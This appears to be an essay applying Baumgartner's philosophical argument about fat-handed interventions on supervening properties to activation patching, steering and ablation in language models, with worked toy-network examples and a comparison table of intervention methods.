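# Fat-handed interventions on supervenient variables in activation patching

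## Features, activations and the causal claims made from patching

Activation patching is a technique for finding out how a neural network produces its output. A researcher records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on one input, writes some of them into a run on a different input, and observes how the output changes. In a related technique, steering, the researcher adds a chosen pattern to the activations during a run. Both are standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers often conclude from a successful patch that an internal *feature*, such as a representation of a country or of a harmful request, causes the behaviour they observed.

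An argument from the philosophy of mind challenges that conclusion. Michael Baumgartner argued that nobody can intervene, in the strict sense that a leading theory of causation requires, on a property that depends wholly on some lower-level state, because any change to the property also changes the state, and the state has effects of its own. Baumgartner was writing about minds and brains. Applying his argument to neural networks is a further step, and no published paper seems to have explicitly done this for activation patching.

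### Activation vectors and feature values

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the activation vector, h. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to the incoming vector, so h is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) compare this running sum to a communication channel. Later layers receive only these vectors as input.

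Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one neuron usually responds to a mixture of properties, so a single entry of h rarely stands for anything a person could name. A network can also represent more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers therefore look for a feature direction, w, which is a list of numbers as long as h that they take to stand for a concept. They may find w by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell singular nouns from plural ones by their activation vectors. Or they may train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

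The feature value z = w·h measures how far an activation vector h extends along the direction w. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. In a toy network with two numbers per vector and w = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (5, 0) has the feature value 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The vectors (1, 3) and (−3, 6) also have the value 3, as does every other point on the straight line through them. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the vectors that share a given value of z fill a space of 4,095 dimensions.

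One vector, however, cannot have two values of the same feature, because the same w and h always give the same product. If z goes from 3 to 4, some entry of h has changed. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Their definitions differ, but Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, identifies two points common to all of them: the relation is not causal, and every change in the higher-level property necessarily comes with a change in its base. The feature value meets both conditions. It is a fact about the vector, not a later effect of it. The vector that gives z its value on a given run is the *realizer* of that value.

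Simple arithmetic shows that z supervenes on h, whereas the claim that the mind supervenes on the brain is a substantive thesis that can be disputed. The network need not contain any component that computes z. A later neuron might have w as its input weights, in which case z would appear inside the network, but the definition of a feature direction doesn't guarantee that such a neuron exists.

### Ablation, patching and steering

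Ablation switches off part of a network, typically by setting some activations to zero, to show what goes wrong without it. The method is imprecise because zeroing activations may destroy any of the information they carry. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that the activations on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" carry several pieces of information at once: that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location.

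Patching is more selective because the replacement activations come from a real run on a chosen input. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save some activations and write them into the Colosseum run. This changes the landmark but not the language or the type of sentence. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activations had something to do with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model stores the language.

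The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, from copying corrupted activations into a working run, which tests whether they are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no visible effect.

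In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to h to raise or lower z by a chosen amount, and the later layers compute from the modified h. This does not require activations from a second run.

### Interventions and fat hands

The background theory is interventionism, developed mainly by the philosopher James Woodward. Informally, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not produce a storm, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. The theory suits laboratory practice, and Millière and Buckner adopt it for neural networks. On their definition, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if a possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, with all other variables in the system held fixed.

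A suitable intervention on X affects Y only through X. Otherwise, the change in Y may have nothing to do with X. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines gives the example of a trial of St John's Wort for depression in which a coin flip decides who gets the herb and who gets a placebo. The coin completely determines the treatment and doesn't directly influence mood, so if mood is still correlated with treatment, the treatment affects mood.

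An intervention that fails the one-route condition is *fat-handed*. Scheines credits the term to Kevin Kelly and compares such an intervention to a chess player whose fat hand knocks over other pieces while reaching for one. A fat-handed intervention may act on Y directly, which Scheines regards as fatal to causal inference. Or it may act on another variable Z that also causes Y, in which case the remedy is to check whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z.

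Baumgartner took the term "fat-handed" from Scheines's 2005 paper and applied it to supervening properties. In *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism*, Fazzini (2025) summarizes the idea that an intervention on a mental property also alters its physical base, and so fails to isolate the mental property from things that are not its effects. Baumgartner concludes in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that, on Woodward's original definitions, a supervening property causes none of the effects of its base.

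A feature value seems to be in the same position. Any change to z also changes h, and the later layers operate on h. Scheines's remedy doesn't help here either, because it would require comparing runs that have the same activation vector but different feature values, and there are no such runs.

### Three claims

Whether this matters depends on what a researcher wants the patching result to show. Suppose a researcher finds a direction w that seems to represent refusal, adds a multiple of it to a chat model's activations, and the model begins to refuse harmless requests.

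The most modest conclusion is the *edit claim*, that changing the activations in this way changes the output. It concerns only h, the particular changes made to h and the prompts in the experiment, not concepts. The evidence for it can be excellent, because a researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without the patch, making the patch the only difference between the two runs at the start. Hardly any experiment on a brain achieves this degree of control.

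A second researcher may conclude that refusal depends on the feature value, however that value is realized. This *feature-level claim* covers activation vectors that nobody has tried. It implies that if two vectors have the same z, swapping one for the other does not change whether the model refuses, though it may change the reply in other ways.

The toy network shows that the edit claim can be true while the feature-level claim is false. Let the output be the second entry of h, and keep w = (0.6, 0.8). Adding five times w to (5, 0) gives (8, 4), which raises the feature value from 3 to 8 and the output from 0 to 4. For steering from this starting point, a plot of output against z would be a straight line. The edit claim is therefore true, but the feature-level claim is false because (5, 0) and (1, 3) share the feature value 3 and produce different outputs, 0 and 3. An experimenter who steered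 only along w from one starting point would not discover this.

The boldest of the three conclusions, the *autonomy claim*, is that the feature is a cause in its own right, with an influence not reducible to that of the activations. It is modeled on a principle about minds, which Baumgartner quotes from Peter Menzies and Christian List, that the causal powers of a mental property are sometimes not a subset of those of the physical property that realizes it. Baumgartner calls this principle probably the most controversial part of non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being reducible to them. The principle implies that some effects have a mental cause in addition to a sufficient physical one, not that minds bring about physical effects that nothing physical could. For a network, the autonomy claim is that h suffices for the output and z is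 a further cause of it. Someone can accept the feature-level claim and reject this one, holding that z is a useful summary of which vectors produce refusals but that only the vectors cause them.

### What researchers conclude from patching

Writers on interpretability seldom separate these claims, and strong causal language about one can be carried over to another. Van Duijn and colleagues say that methods that only observe a network find correlations, while patching permits "definitive causal claims" and leads towards "rigorous causal proof". They measure success by the share of the gap between a corrupted run and a clean run that the patch closes, and treat a component that closes nearly all of it as a sufficient causal mediator of the information under study. "Definitive" is a fair word for the edit claim on the prompts tested. Calling the component a mediator of that information is a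 stronger claim, because the patch replaces a whole vector of numbers and the score does not show which aspect of the vector produced the effect.

Their chapter on machine cognition is more guarded. It uses a classic psychological test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is out of the room. Suppose a probe finds a direction for where Maxi believes the chocolate is, and pushing the activations along it changes the model's answer from "blue" to "green". Van Duijn and colleagues write that the representation is then likely to be causally involved in the behaviour. They rank such evidence above test scores and probing alone, but add that it is still scarce.

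Millière and Buckner explicitly infer claims about information from interventions on activations. In their example, a researcher copies some of the activations from a run on a prompt about the capital of France into a run about the capital of Germany. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", they take this as evidence that the patched component contains the relevant information and that the information is "causally implicated" in the result. They make a similar inference about Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue records of Othello games. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg shifted its representation of an empty square in the direction that represents "occupied by the current player", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner take this to demonstrate that the linearly represented board state "causally determines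 the model's outputs".

That is at least a feature-level claim, and the experiment supports it more than a mere change in output would, because the new moves fit what the direction supposedly means. A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce legal moves for the altered board. Yet such an experiment holds less fixed than Woodward's definition seems to require. Millière and Buckner say that a method for removing a feature from the activations leaves the vectors' other meaningful dimensions intact. The other features stay fixed, but the activation vector has to change, since otherwise the feature would still be there. Millière and Buckner also warn that these methods may produce interpretability illusions, from spurious features or spurious causal dependencies.

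*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to match claims to evidence. It sorts questions by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals about a single case, and uses refusal as its running example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, that shows only that refusal is decodable there. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, since changing other components might have had the same effect. Nor does it show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

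Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to steering. A vector that reliably pushes a model towards refusal gives a "control handle" on the behaviour. Saying that the model has a refusal variable means claiming that the vector corresponds to an internal causal variable through which the model computes its answer, and controllability alone does not establish that. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the vector may work through a shortcut that the model does not ordinarily use. In the terms used above, they accept the edit claim but ask for more evidence for the feature-level claim.

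The looser usage seems to be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the rungs of Pearl's causal ladder, so it measures how the sentences can be read more than what their writers believed.

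Joshi and colleagues think further work could narrow the gap between handle and variable. They would like to see a steering vector keep its effect on new kinds of text, act within a limited part of the activation space, and combine in the right way with the model's other computations. But each of those tests would set the feature value by changing the activation vector, as every patch does, and Baumgartner's objection applies to any such intervention. Which of the three claims still holds if every intervention on a feature also changes its realizer?

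## Baumgartner's argument, step by step

Baumgartner deduces his objection from two definitions in Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), so its force depends on their exact wording. He calls the definition of a cause (M) and the definition of an intervention variable (IV).

### Woodward's two definitions

Millière and Buckner adopt the first half of (M) as their definition of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y if a possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables are held fixed. Woodward makes this relative to a chosen set of variables, so only the others in that set have to stay fixed. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off the chain stay fixed. For instance, an early layer of a network affects the output only through the later layers, so it is a contributing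 cause and not a direct one relative to a set that includes the later layers' vectors.

In Woodward's theory, an intervention can be "possible" even if nobody can carry it out. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides although nobody can adjust it. The theory requires only that there be a fact about what would happen to the tides if something did adjust it.

(IV) lays down what the something must be like. A variable I, such as a coin flip or a patch, is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if it meets four conditions:

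1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch. At some settings of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. Woodward exempts variables by which X itself acts on Y, and also variables that lie between I and X and have no effect on Y except through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path bypassing X.

The switch condition is easy to meet in a network. A patch that overwrites h meets it, because z no longer depends on the earlier layers. Steering does not strictly meet it, because the new value of z is the old value plus a fixed amount, but a researcher can set z to a chosen number instead.

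The last two conditions exclude different mistakes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates with two experiments. In the first, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because of the placebo effect. The third condition forbids this because giving the drug causes recovery by a route that bypasses the drug's chemistry. In the second, an experimenter looks up the atmospheric pressure and sets a barometer's needle by hand to match. The needle still predicts storms because its setting is correlated with their real cause. Only the fourth condition excludes this, since setting the needle has no effect on the weather.

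(M) defines causes in terms of interventions, and (IV) defines interventions in terms of causes. Woodward accepts this circularity because his aim was to show how the two notions fit together, not to reduce causation to something else.

### Manipulability, fixability and independence

From these definitions, Baumgartner derives three conditions that must hold if X causes Y. An intervention on X with respect to Y must be possible (*manipulability*). It must also be possible, during the intervention, to hold fixed the variables in the set that are off the path from X to Y (*fixability*). And it must be possible for some variable to change X while being statistically independent of every cause of Y that is off that path (*independence*). If independence fails, no intervention on X with respect to Y is possible, so manipulability fails and X does not cause Y.

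Fixability is the most disputable of the three. Woodward never lists it as a necessary condition in *Making Things Happen*, and whether it is one depends on how one reads the "when" in (M), which refers to an intervention that will change Y "when one holds fixed" the other variables. Baumgartner distinguishes three readings in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*. The first treats the whole definition as a conditional ("if someone intervenes and holds the rest fixed, Y changes"), which is true whenever the intervention is impossible. Every variable would then cause itself, since nothing can intervene on a variable with respect to itself. A stricter reading makes manipulability necessary but not fixability, and the strictest makes both necessary. Baumgartner thinks the strictest fits Woodward's intentions best, but the argument against supervening causes works on either of the two stricter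 readings, because a failure of manipulability is enough.

### Shamus's belief and Shamus's brain

Baumgartner first presented the argument in 2009, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, using the following example. Shamus believes that speculative assets promise high profits and reaches for the phone to call an investment banker. Let M1 be the belief, P1 the brain state that realizes it, and P2 the contraction of Shamus's arm muscles. The question is whether M1 causes P2.

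The fuller derivation of 2010 has nine steps, three of which are premises:

1. Premise: Woodward's definitions are correct. M1 causes P2 if and only if a possible intervention on M1 would change P2 while the off-path variables stay fixed.
2. So if M1 causes P2, there could be a variable that changes M1 and is statistically independent of every cause of P2 that is off the path from M1 to P2.
3. Premise: M1 supervenes on P1 and is not identical to it.
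4. Premise: P1 causes P2.
5. Supervenience is not a causal relation, so M1 and P1 are distinct and neither causes the other.
6. Supervenience also means that M1 cannot change without a change in P1.
7. P1 therefore has a causal path to P2 that does not include M1.
8. So if M1 causes P2, there could be a variable that changes M1 and is statistically independent of P1.
9. No such variable is possible, because whatever changes M1 is correlated with changes in P1. M1 does not cause P2.

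Fixability fails as well, since nobody can hold P1 still while changing M1.

The conclusion goes against a strong intuition. When Shamus is told about a credit crunch, his arm relaxes, and most people would call that intervening on his belief and watching the effect. Baumgartner grants that it is an intervention in the everyday sense. But it is not one in Woodward's sense, because the news also changes Shamus's brain state, which is another cause of the contraction.

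### The same steps for a feature value

Here the feature value z replaces M1, the activation vector h replaces P1, and the model's *logits* replace P2. The logits are the scores that the final layer gives to every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses them to pick the next token. If z causes the logits, it must be possible for a variable to change z while being statistically independent of h. But a variable that is independent of h is also independent of anything computed from h alone, including z = w·h. No such variable can exist, so z does not cause the logits.

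The edit claim is compatible with this argument, but the autonomy claim is not. The feature-level claim could still hold as a statement about which vectors produce which outputs, but a researcher could no longer say that the feature causes those outputs.

The premise that z supervenes on h holds because z is calculated from h by simple arithmetic, and the premise that the two are not identical holds because many vectors share each value of z.

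A researcher can test the premise that h causes the logits by overwriting h with any vector, even a random one, because the edit affects the logits only through h. Edits that leave z unchanged can also change the output, as swapping (5, 0) for (1, 3) did in the toy network, so the effect of overwriting h need not come from a change in z. In a language model, the logits encode the choice among tens of thousands of tokens, so it would be very surprising if they depended on a single direction.

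The weak point is the step from "distinct" to "has a causal path of its own". Suppose the toy network's output is the sum of the two entries of h, and take w = (1, 0), so that z is the first entry. The first entry can't change unless the vector changes, it is not identical to the vector, and neither causes the other. Baumgartner's steps then imply that the first entry does not cause the output, and the same holds for the second entry, even though the network computes its output by adding the two.

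This conclusion must be wrong, and the natural explanation is that h is not a rival to its own entries, because it is just those entries taken together. If that rescues a single entry from the argument, it seems to rescue a feature value too, since the two differ only in the choice of axes used to measure the vector. Baumgartner aimed the argument at non-reductive physicalists, but also accepts that whatever is defined in terms of something else is reducible to it, and a feature value is defined in terms of h. So the premise about distinctness is literally true in a network, but the distinctness is weaker than what non-reductive physicalists claim for minds.

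Fully reducing the feature to the states that realize it would block the argument. On the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's model of reduction, each instance of a higher-level property is identical to the state that realizes it. In a run where h is (5, 0), the feature's having the value 3 would be the same thing as h's being (5, 0), with the same effects. Baumgartner agrees that the derivation then fails, because there are no longer two distinct things to separate. The feature would again be a cause, but hardly one independent of h.

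### Leaving the activation vector out

A researcher might reply that causal claims are relative to a set of variables, and that the set of interest contains only z and the logits. Since h is not in that set, the researcher would not have to hold it fixed. Markus Eronen made a similar proposal about mental causes in 2012.

Leaving h out of the variable set does not work, because only (M) is relative to a variable set. (IV) requires an intervention on z with respect to the logits to be independent of *all* the causes of the logits that bypass z, including any left out of the set. The unqualified "cause" in (IV) means a cause relative to at least one variable set, so h still counts. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that Woodward changed the definition of a contributing cause in 2008 to remove its relativity to a variable set.

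Baumgartner argues against making (IV) relative too, using an ordinary common-cause structure that involves no supervenience. Z1 causes I, which causes X. Z1 also causes Z2, which causes Y. There is no causal path from X to Y. To illustrate with weather, a fall in pressure (Z1) prompts a lighthouse keeper to turn the barometer's needle by hand (I), and the needle moves (X). The same fall in pressure produces clouds (Z2), which bring a storm (Y). If the set contains only I, X and Y, the keeper's action meets every relativized condition. It moves the needle, it has no other route to the storm within the set, and the set contains no other causes of the storm that it could be correlated with. Since storms follow when the keeper turns the needle, the relativized definition would imply that the needle causes storms, and so would fail to distinguish causes from mere correlates.

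Under such a definition, patching experiments would yield far too many causes. When a researcher copies a whole activation vector from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, the feature values along almost all directions change, including directions picked at random. Each of those values would count as a cause of the switch from "Rome" to "Paris", relative to a set that contains only that value and the logits.

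### Treating the vector as a stepping stone

(IV) allows an intervention to change some causes of Y besides X. Woodward exempts variables that lie between the intervention and X, provided they affect Y only through X. For example, an experimenter who turns on a lamp by flipping a switch may also change the current in the wire. The same exemption might cover h if the patch changed h, h changed z, and z changed the logits.

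One obstacle to applying the exemption is that z supervenes on h, and supervenience is not causation, so h does not cause z. If a later neuron has w as its input weights, that neuron's input is an effect of h, and we could let z stand for that input instead. But the exemption would still require that h affect the logits only through the neuron, and h normally affects them in many other ways because the running sum carries it to all the later layers.

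The exemption would apply if the output depended on z alone. If the toy network's output were 2z, the vectors (5, 0) and (1, 3) would both give 6, and h would make no difference beyond its feature value. But the feature-level claim asserts this, so a researcher would need other evidence for the claim before using the exemption.

### Refusal as a higher-level effect

In a footnote to the 2010 derivation, Baumgartner notes a more promising possibility, that M1 may still cause another mental property, M2, which supervenes on P2. P1 causes P2, but P2 fixes M2 without causing it. If P1 is therefore not a cause of M2, an intervention on M1 with respect to M2 need not be independent of P1.

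*The Logical Form of Interventionism* also shows that, on the strictest reading of (M), M1 is not a direct cause even of M2 if the variable set includes P1, because nobody can hold P1 fixed while changing M1. But whether P1 must be held fixed depends on the set. Dropping P1 from the set helps here, unlike before, because (IV) no longer requires independence from P1.

Interpretability researchers who study refusal usually want to know whether the model refuses, rather than what its exact logits are, and a model can refuse in thousands of wordings. Philosophers have defended mental causes along similar lines. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), a belief causes someone to hail a cab. The brain state explains the particular way the arm goes up, and the belief explains why the movement counts as hailing a cab. For a chat model, h would explain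 the exact words and z would explain why they amount to a refusal.

Refusal does seem to supervene on something lower, but what that is depends on how researchers measure refusal. If they compare the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" at the start of the reply, the logits determine the resulting score without causing it, just as h determines z. If refusal is a property of the finished text, the text determines it, and the logits help cause the text. In both cases refusal can serve as M2. But a verdict that a human judge types into a spreadsheet is a later event with ordinary causes, including h, and under the original argument, z cannot be one of them. So z might cause the refusal, but not the words that make it up or the judge's record of it.

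The footnote depends on the assumption that h is not a cause of refusal. Woodward's definitions let us test this by changing h while holding z fixed and checking whether the model still refuses. If some of these edits turn a refusal into an answer, h affects refusal by a path that does not include z, and independence fails again. If none does, the definitions allow z to be the cause and h not, but they also allow the reverse. Each verdict is consistent once assumed, and the circularity between (M) and (IV) leaves no way to choose between them. Either way, refusal can be an effect of z only if vectors with the same feature value always give the same result, refusal or answer, which is the feature-level claim again.

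But it would be a mistake to dismiss all higher-level effects. Some electrical states in a chip realize the activation vector h and others realize the logits, so a researcher who says that h causes the logits is already claiming that one higher-level variable causes another.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim had argued since the 1980s that physical causes leave nothing for mental properties to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the two principles on which arguments of this type rely. The first, completeness, is that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The second is that physical effects are not systematically overdetermined, meaning that they do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself. If the brain state is sufficient for Shamus's muscle contraction, and the contraction doesn't have two sufficient causes, then the belief contributes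 nothing to it. Kim wrote that a mental cause would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and asked what entitles it to do so.

The argument depends heavily on the ban on overdetermination, and Kim presented the reasoning as resting on an intuitive understanding of causation. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested whether laypeople share that understanding in three experiments, reported in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*. Participants were willing to count both a higher-level property and its realizers as causes, and were not troubled by the resulting overdetermination. This is evidence about intuitions rather than causation itself, but it weakens an argument that appeals to intuition.

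Baumgartner's version makes no such appeal. Woodward's theory even permits systematic overdetermination, as Baumgartner shows with four neurons. Whenever A fires, it makes both B and C fire, and either one is enough to make D fire. An experimenter could insert electrodes, keep C silent and switch B on and off, and D would follow B. D would also follow C if B were kept silent, so both count as causes of D. Shamus's belief, unlike B, does not count as a cause because no electrode could switch the belief while keeping the brain state the same.

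Baumgartner's argument also does not require the lower-level cause to be sufficient for the effect. This matters for networks because the vector at one token position seldom determines the output alone, since later layers also read the vectors at other positions. Kim's argument would have to treat all the vectors in a layer together, and it would need a reason to rule out overdetermination, since networks may contain backup components. Baumgartner's argument applies to a single vector as long as that vector makes some difference to the logits.

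### Shapiro and Sober's objection

Baumgartner was replying to philosophers who had hoped to use Woodward's theory to defend mental causation against Kim. In 2007, Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued that what they called the master argument for epiphenomenalism (the view that mental properties have no physical effects) requires an impossible comparison. To find out whether a belief adds anything to the effect of its brain state, one would have to compare a case where both are present with a case where the brain state is present without the belief, and there are no cases of the second kind. Shapiro and Sober also thought such cases irrelevant, because a cause need not have an influence additional to that of its base. They wrote that a test of whether X causes Y should hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not the base of X.

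Patching follows this advice closely. The common causes of z and the logits are the prompt and the earlier layers, which are the same in the patched and unpatched runs. The researcher changes z, lets h change with it, and looks at the output.

Baumgartner replies that this may be sensible advice but is not Woodward's 2003 theory, which makes independence and fixability necessary for causation. Shapiro and Sober would need a weaker theory, which Baumgartner reconstructs. Under this theory, when it is possible to intervene on X with the off-path variables fixed, X causes Y if and only if the intervention changes Y. When no such intervention is possible, the theory does not determine whether X causes Y. Woodward seemed to move in this direction in 2008, writing that a causal claim associated with impossible interventions is "illegitimate or ill-defined".

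The weaker theory blocks the derivation but gives little support to belief in higher-level causes. The statement that Shamus's belief moved Shamus's arm would no longer be false, but it would be either meaningless or untestable by interventions. The same would be true of the statement that a feature value changed the logits. Shapiro and Sober had wanted interventions to *reveal* the effects of higher-level properties. Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober’s Empirical Approach*, sided with Kim against them using a different argument.

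Baumgartner agrees with Shapiro and Sober that the conclusion, that mental properties have no physical effects, is false, and that whether higher-level properties have lower-level effects is a question for science. Since the argument is valid, at least one premise must be false. Baumgartner does not question the causal role of the physical base and names two other candidates: Woodward's definitions, which may be too restrictive, and the view that higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones without reducing to them. In a network, the supervenience of z on h cannot be given up, and experiments confirm that h affects the logits. The remaining candidates are the definitions and the treatment of z and h as separate, competing causes, which already gave the wrong answer for a single entry of the vector. Woodward chose to amend the definitions so that an intervention on a variable may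 also change its realizer.

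## What a patch or a steering vector changes

Even if an intervention on a feature value is allowed to change its realizer too, a researcher still has to set the activations to a particular vector. Many vectors share any given feature value, and different patching and steering methods produce different ones.

A network with two numbers per activation vector is enough to show this. The feature direction is w = (1, 1), so the feature value z is the sum of the two entries. The network computes h = (1, 1) on the original input, so z = 2. It computes h = (5, −1) on a second input, the source, so z = 4. The researcher wants to know what the network would have done on the original input if z had been 4.

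### Copying the whole vector

A full patch replaces h with the source vector:

h′ = h_source

In the example, h′ = (5, −1), so z is now 4. An advantage is that the network produced this vector on a real input, but the patch also brings over every other difference between the source vector and h.

Researchers often patch something smaller, and Heimersheim and Nanda list the options, which include the output of a single attention head (a component that moves information between token positions). If the head adds c to the running sum on the original input, giving h, and adds c_source on the other input, then patching its output replaces h with h′ = h − c + c_source, which is usually a vector that neither run produced.

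### Patching along one direction

To change z without copying the rest of the source vector, a researcher can move h along w just far enough:

h′ = h + ((w·h_source − w·h)/(w·w))w

The patch has to raise z by w·h_source − w·h, which is 2 here. Adding w once raises z by w·w, which is also 2, so the patch adds w once and gives (2, 2). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) states the formula for a direction of length 1, so it doesn't need to divide by w·w. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the operation directional activation patching.

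Any activation vector is the sum of a part along w and a remainder that contributes nothing to z. The source vector (5, −1) is (2, 2) plus the remainder (3, −3), and h = (1, 1) has no remainder. A direction patch combines the source's part along w with h's remainder, and a full patch takes both parts from the source.

Of all the vectors with z = 4, (2, 2) is the closest to h. It is about 1.4 units away, while (5, −1) is about 4.5 units away. The direction patch is therefore the minimal intervention on z when distance is measured in these units, but a change of units can change which vector is closest. Suppose someone rewrites the toy network so that the second entry is twice as large and every later weight applied to it is half as large. The network's outputs stay the same, but the feature direction becomes (1, 0.5), and the direction patch now gives (2.6, 1.4) in the old units, which is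 a different realizer of z = 4.

A direction patch can also produce a vector unlike any that occurs naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. Suppose the vectors for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first entry of the disc's rightmost point with the second entry of its top point gives a vector outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the center. For any shape except a box lined up with the axes, some pair of points in the shape can be combined this way to give a point outside it.

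### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Steering raises the feature value z by α(w·v). With v = w and α = 1, it gives (2, 2), the same as the direction patch. The two give different results when z starts at a value other than 2, because the direction patch always sets z to 4, while steering always adds 2 to it.

The vector v often differs from the direction a probe uses to read the feature. A common choice is the average activation vector for inputs with the property minus the average for inputs without it. If there were one input of each kind, with vectors (5, −1) and (1, 1), then v would be (4, −2), and adding it once to h would be the same as a full patch. With several inputs of each kind, the result may not match the vector of any input. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the inputs with the property give (1, 0,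 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those without it give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which has a negative last entry, although no input in the example produces a negative entry.

Steering can also produce feature values that patching cannot. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that some activations may have the same value for every possible input. Copying these activations from another run has no effect, but a steering vector can still change them.

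Zero ablation sets h′ = (0, 0), and mean ablation sets h′ to the average vector over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. Directional ablation removes only the part along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w

Directional and zero ablation both change h = (1, 1) to (0, 0), because h has no remainder. For (5, −1), zero ablation gives (0, 0) and directional ablation gives (3, −3), but the feature value is 0 in both cases. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes Arditi and colleagues' version of directional ablation, which repeats the removal at every layer and token position. Removing the direction at one layer would not be enough to keep z at 0, since later layers can write along w again.

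### Clamping a latent

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector, h, into a long list of mostly zero numbers called latents, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximation of h. The encoder computes a latent's activation, a, by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h, usually adding a constant, and setting the result to zero if it is below a threshold. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, d, and adds up the results.

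Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one latent to a chosen value a*, run the decoder, and add back the part of h that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The other latents and the reconstruction error are the same before and after, so they cancel, which leaves

h′ = h + (a* − a)d

Clamping therefore moves h along the decoder direction, but the encoder may read the latent along a different direction. Suppose the encoder reads along w = (1, 1), with no constant, and the decoder direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). Then a = 2, and clamping it to 4 gives h′ = (2.2, 2.6). If the researcher ran the encoder again on h′, it would give z = 4.8, not 4. The two values agree only if w·d = 1. Jørgensen and Hansen expect the decoder directions to represent features better, because a direction that is good for detecting a signal may also reflect other things.

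Clamping often makes large changes. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each latent. Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

| Operation | New vector h′ | Result from h = (1, 1) | New z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full patch | h_source | (5, −1) | 4 |
| Direction patch | h + ((w·h_source − w·h)/(w·w))w | (2, 2) | 4 |
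| Steering, v = w, α = 1 | h + αv | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Directional ablation | h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clamping from 2 to 4, d = (0.6, 0.8) | h + (a* − a)d | (2.2, 2.6) | 4.8 |

### Two kinds of fat-handedness

Every operation in the table must change h, because z cannot change unless h does. On Woodward's original definitions, this *unavoidable change of realizer* is enough to make the intervention on z fat-handed, and no improvement in technique can prevent that.

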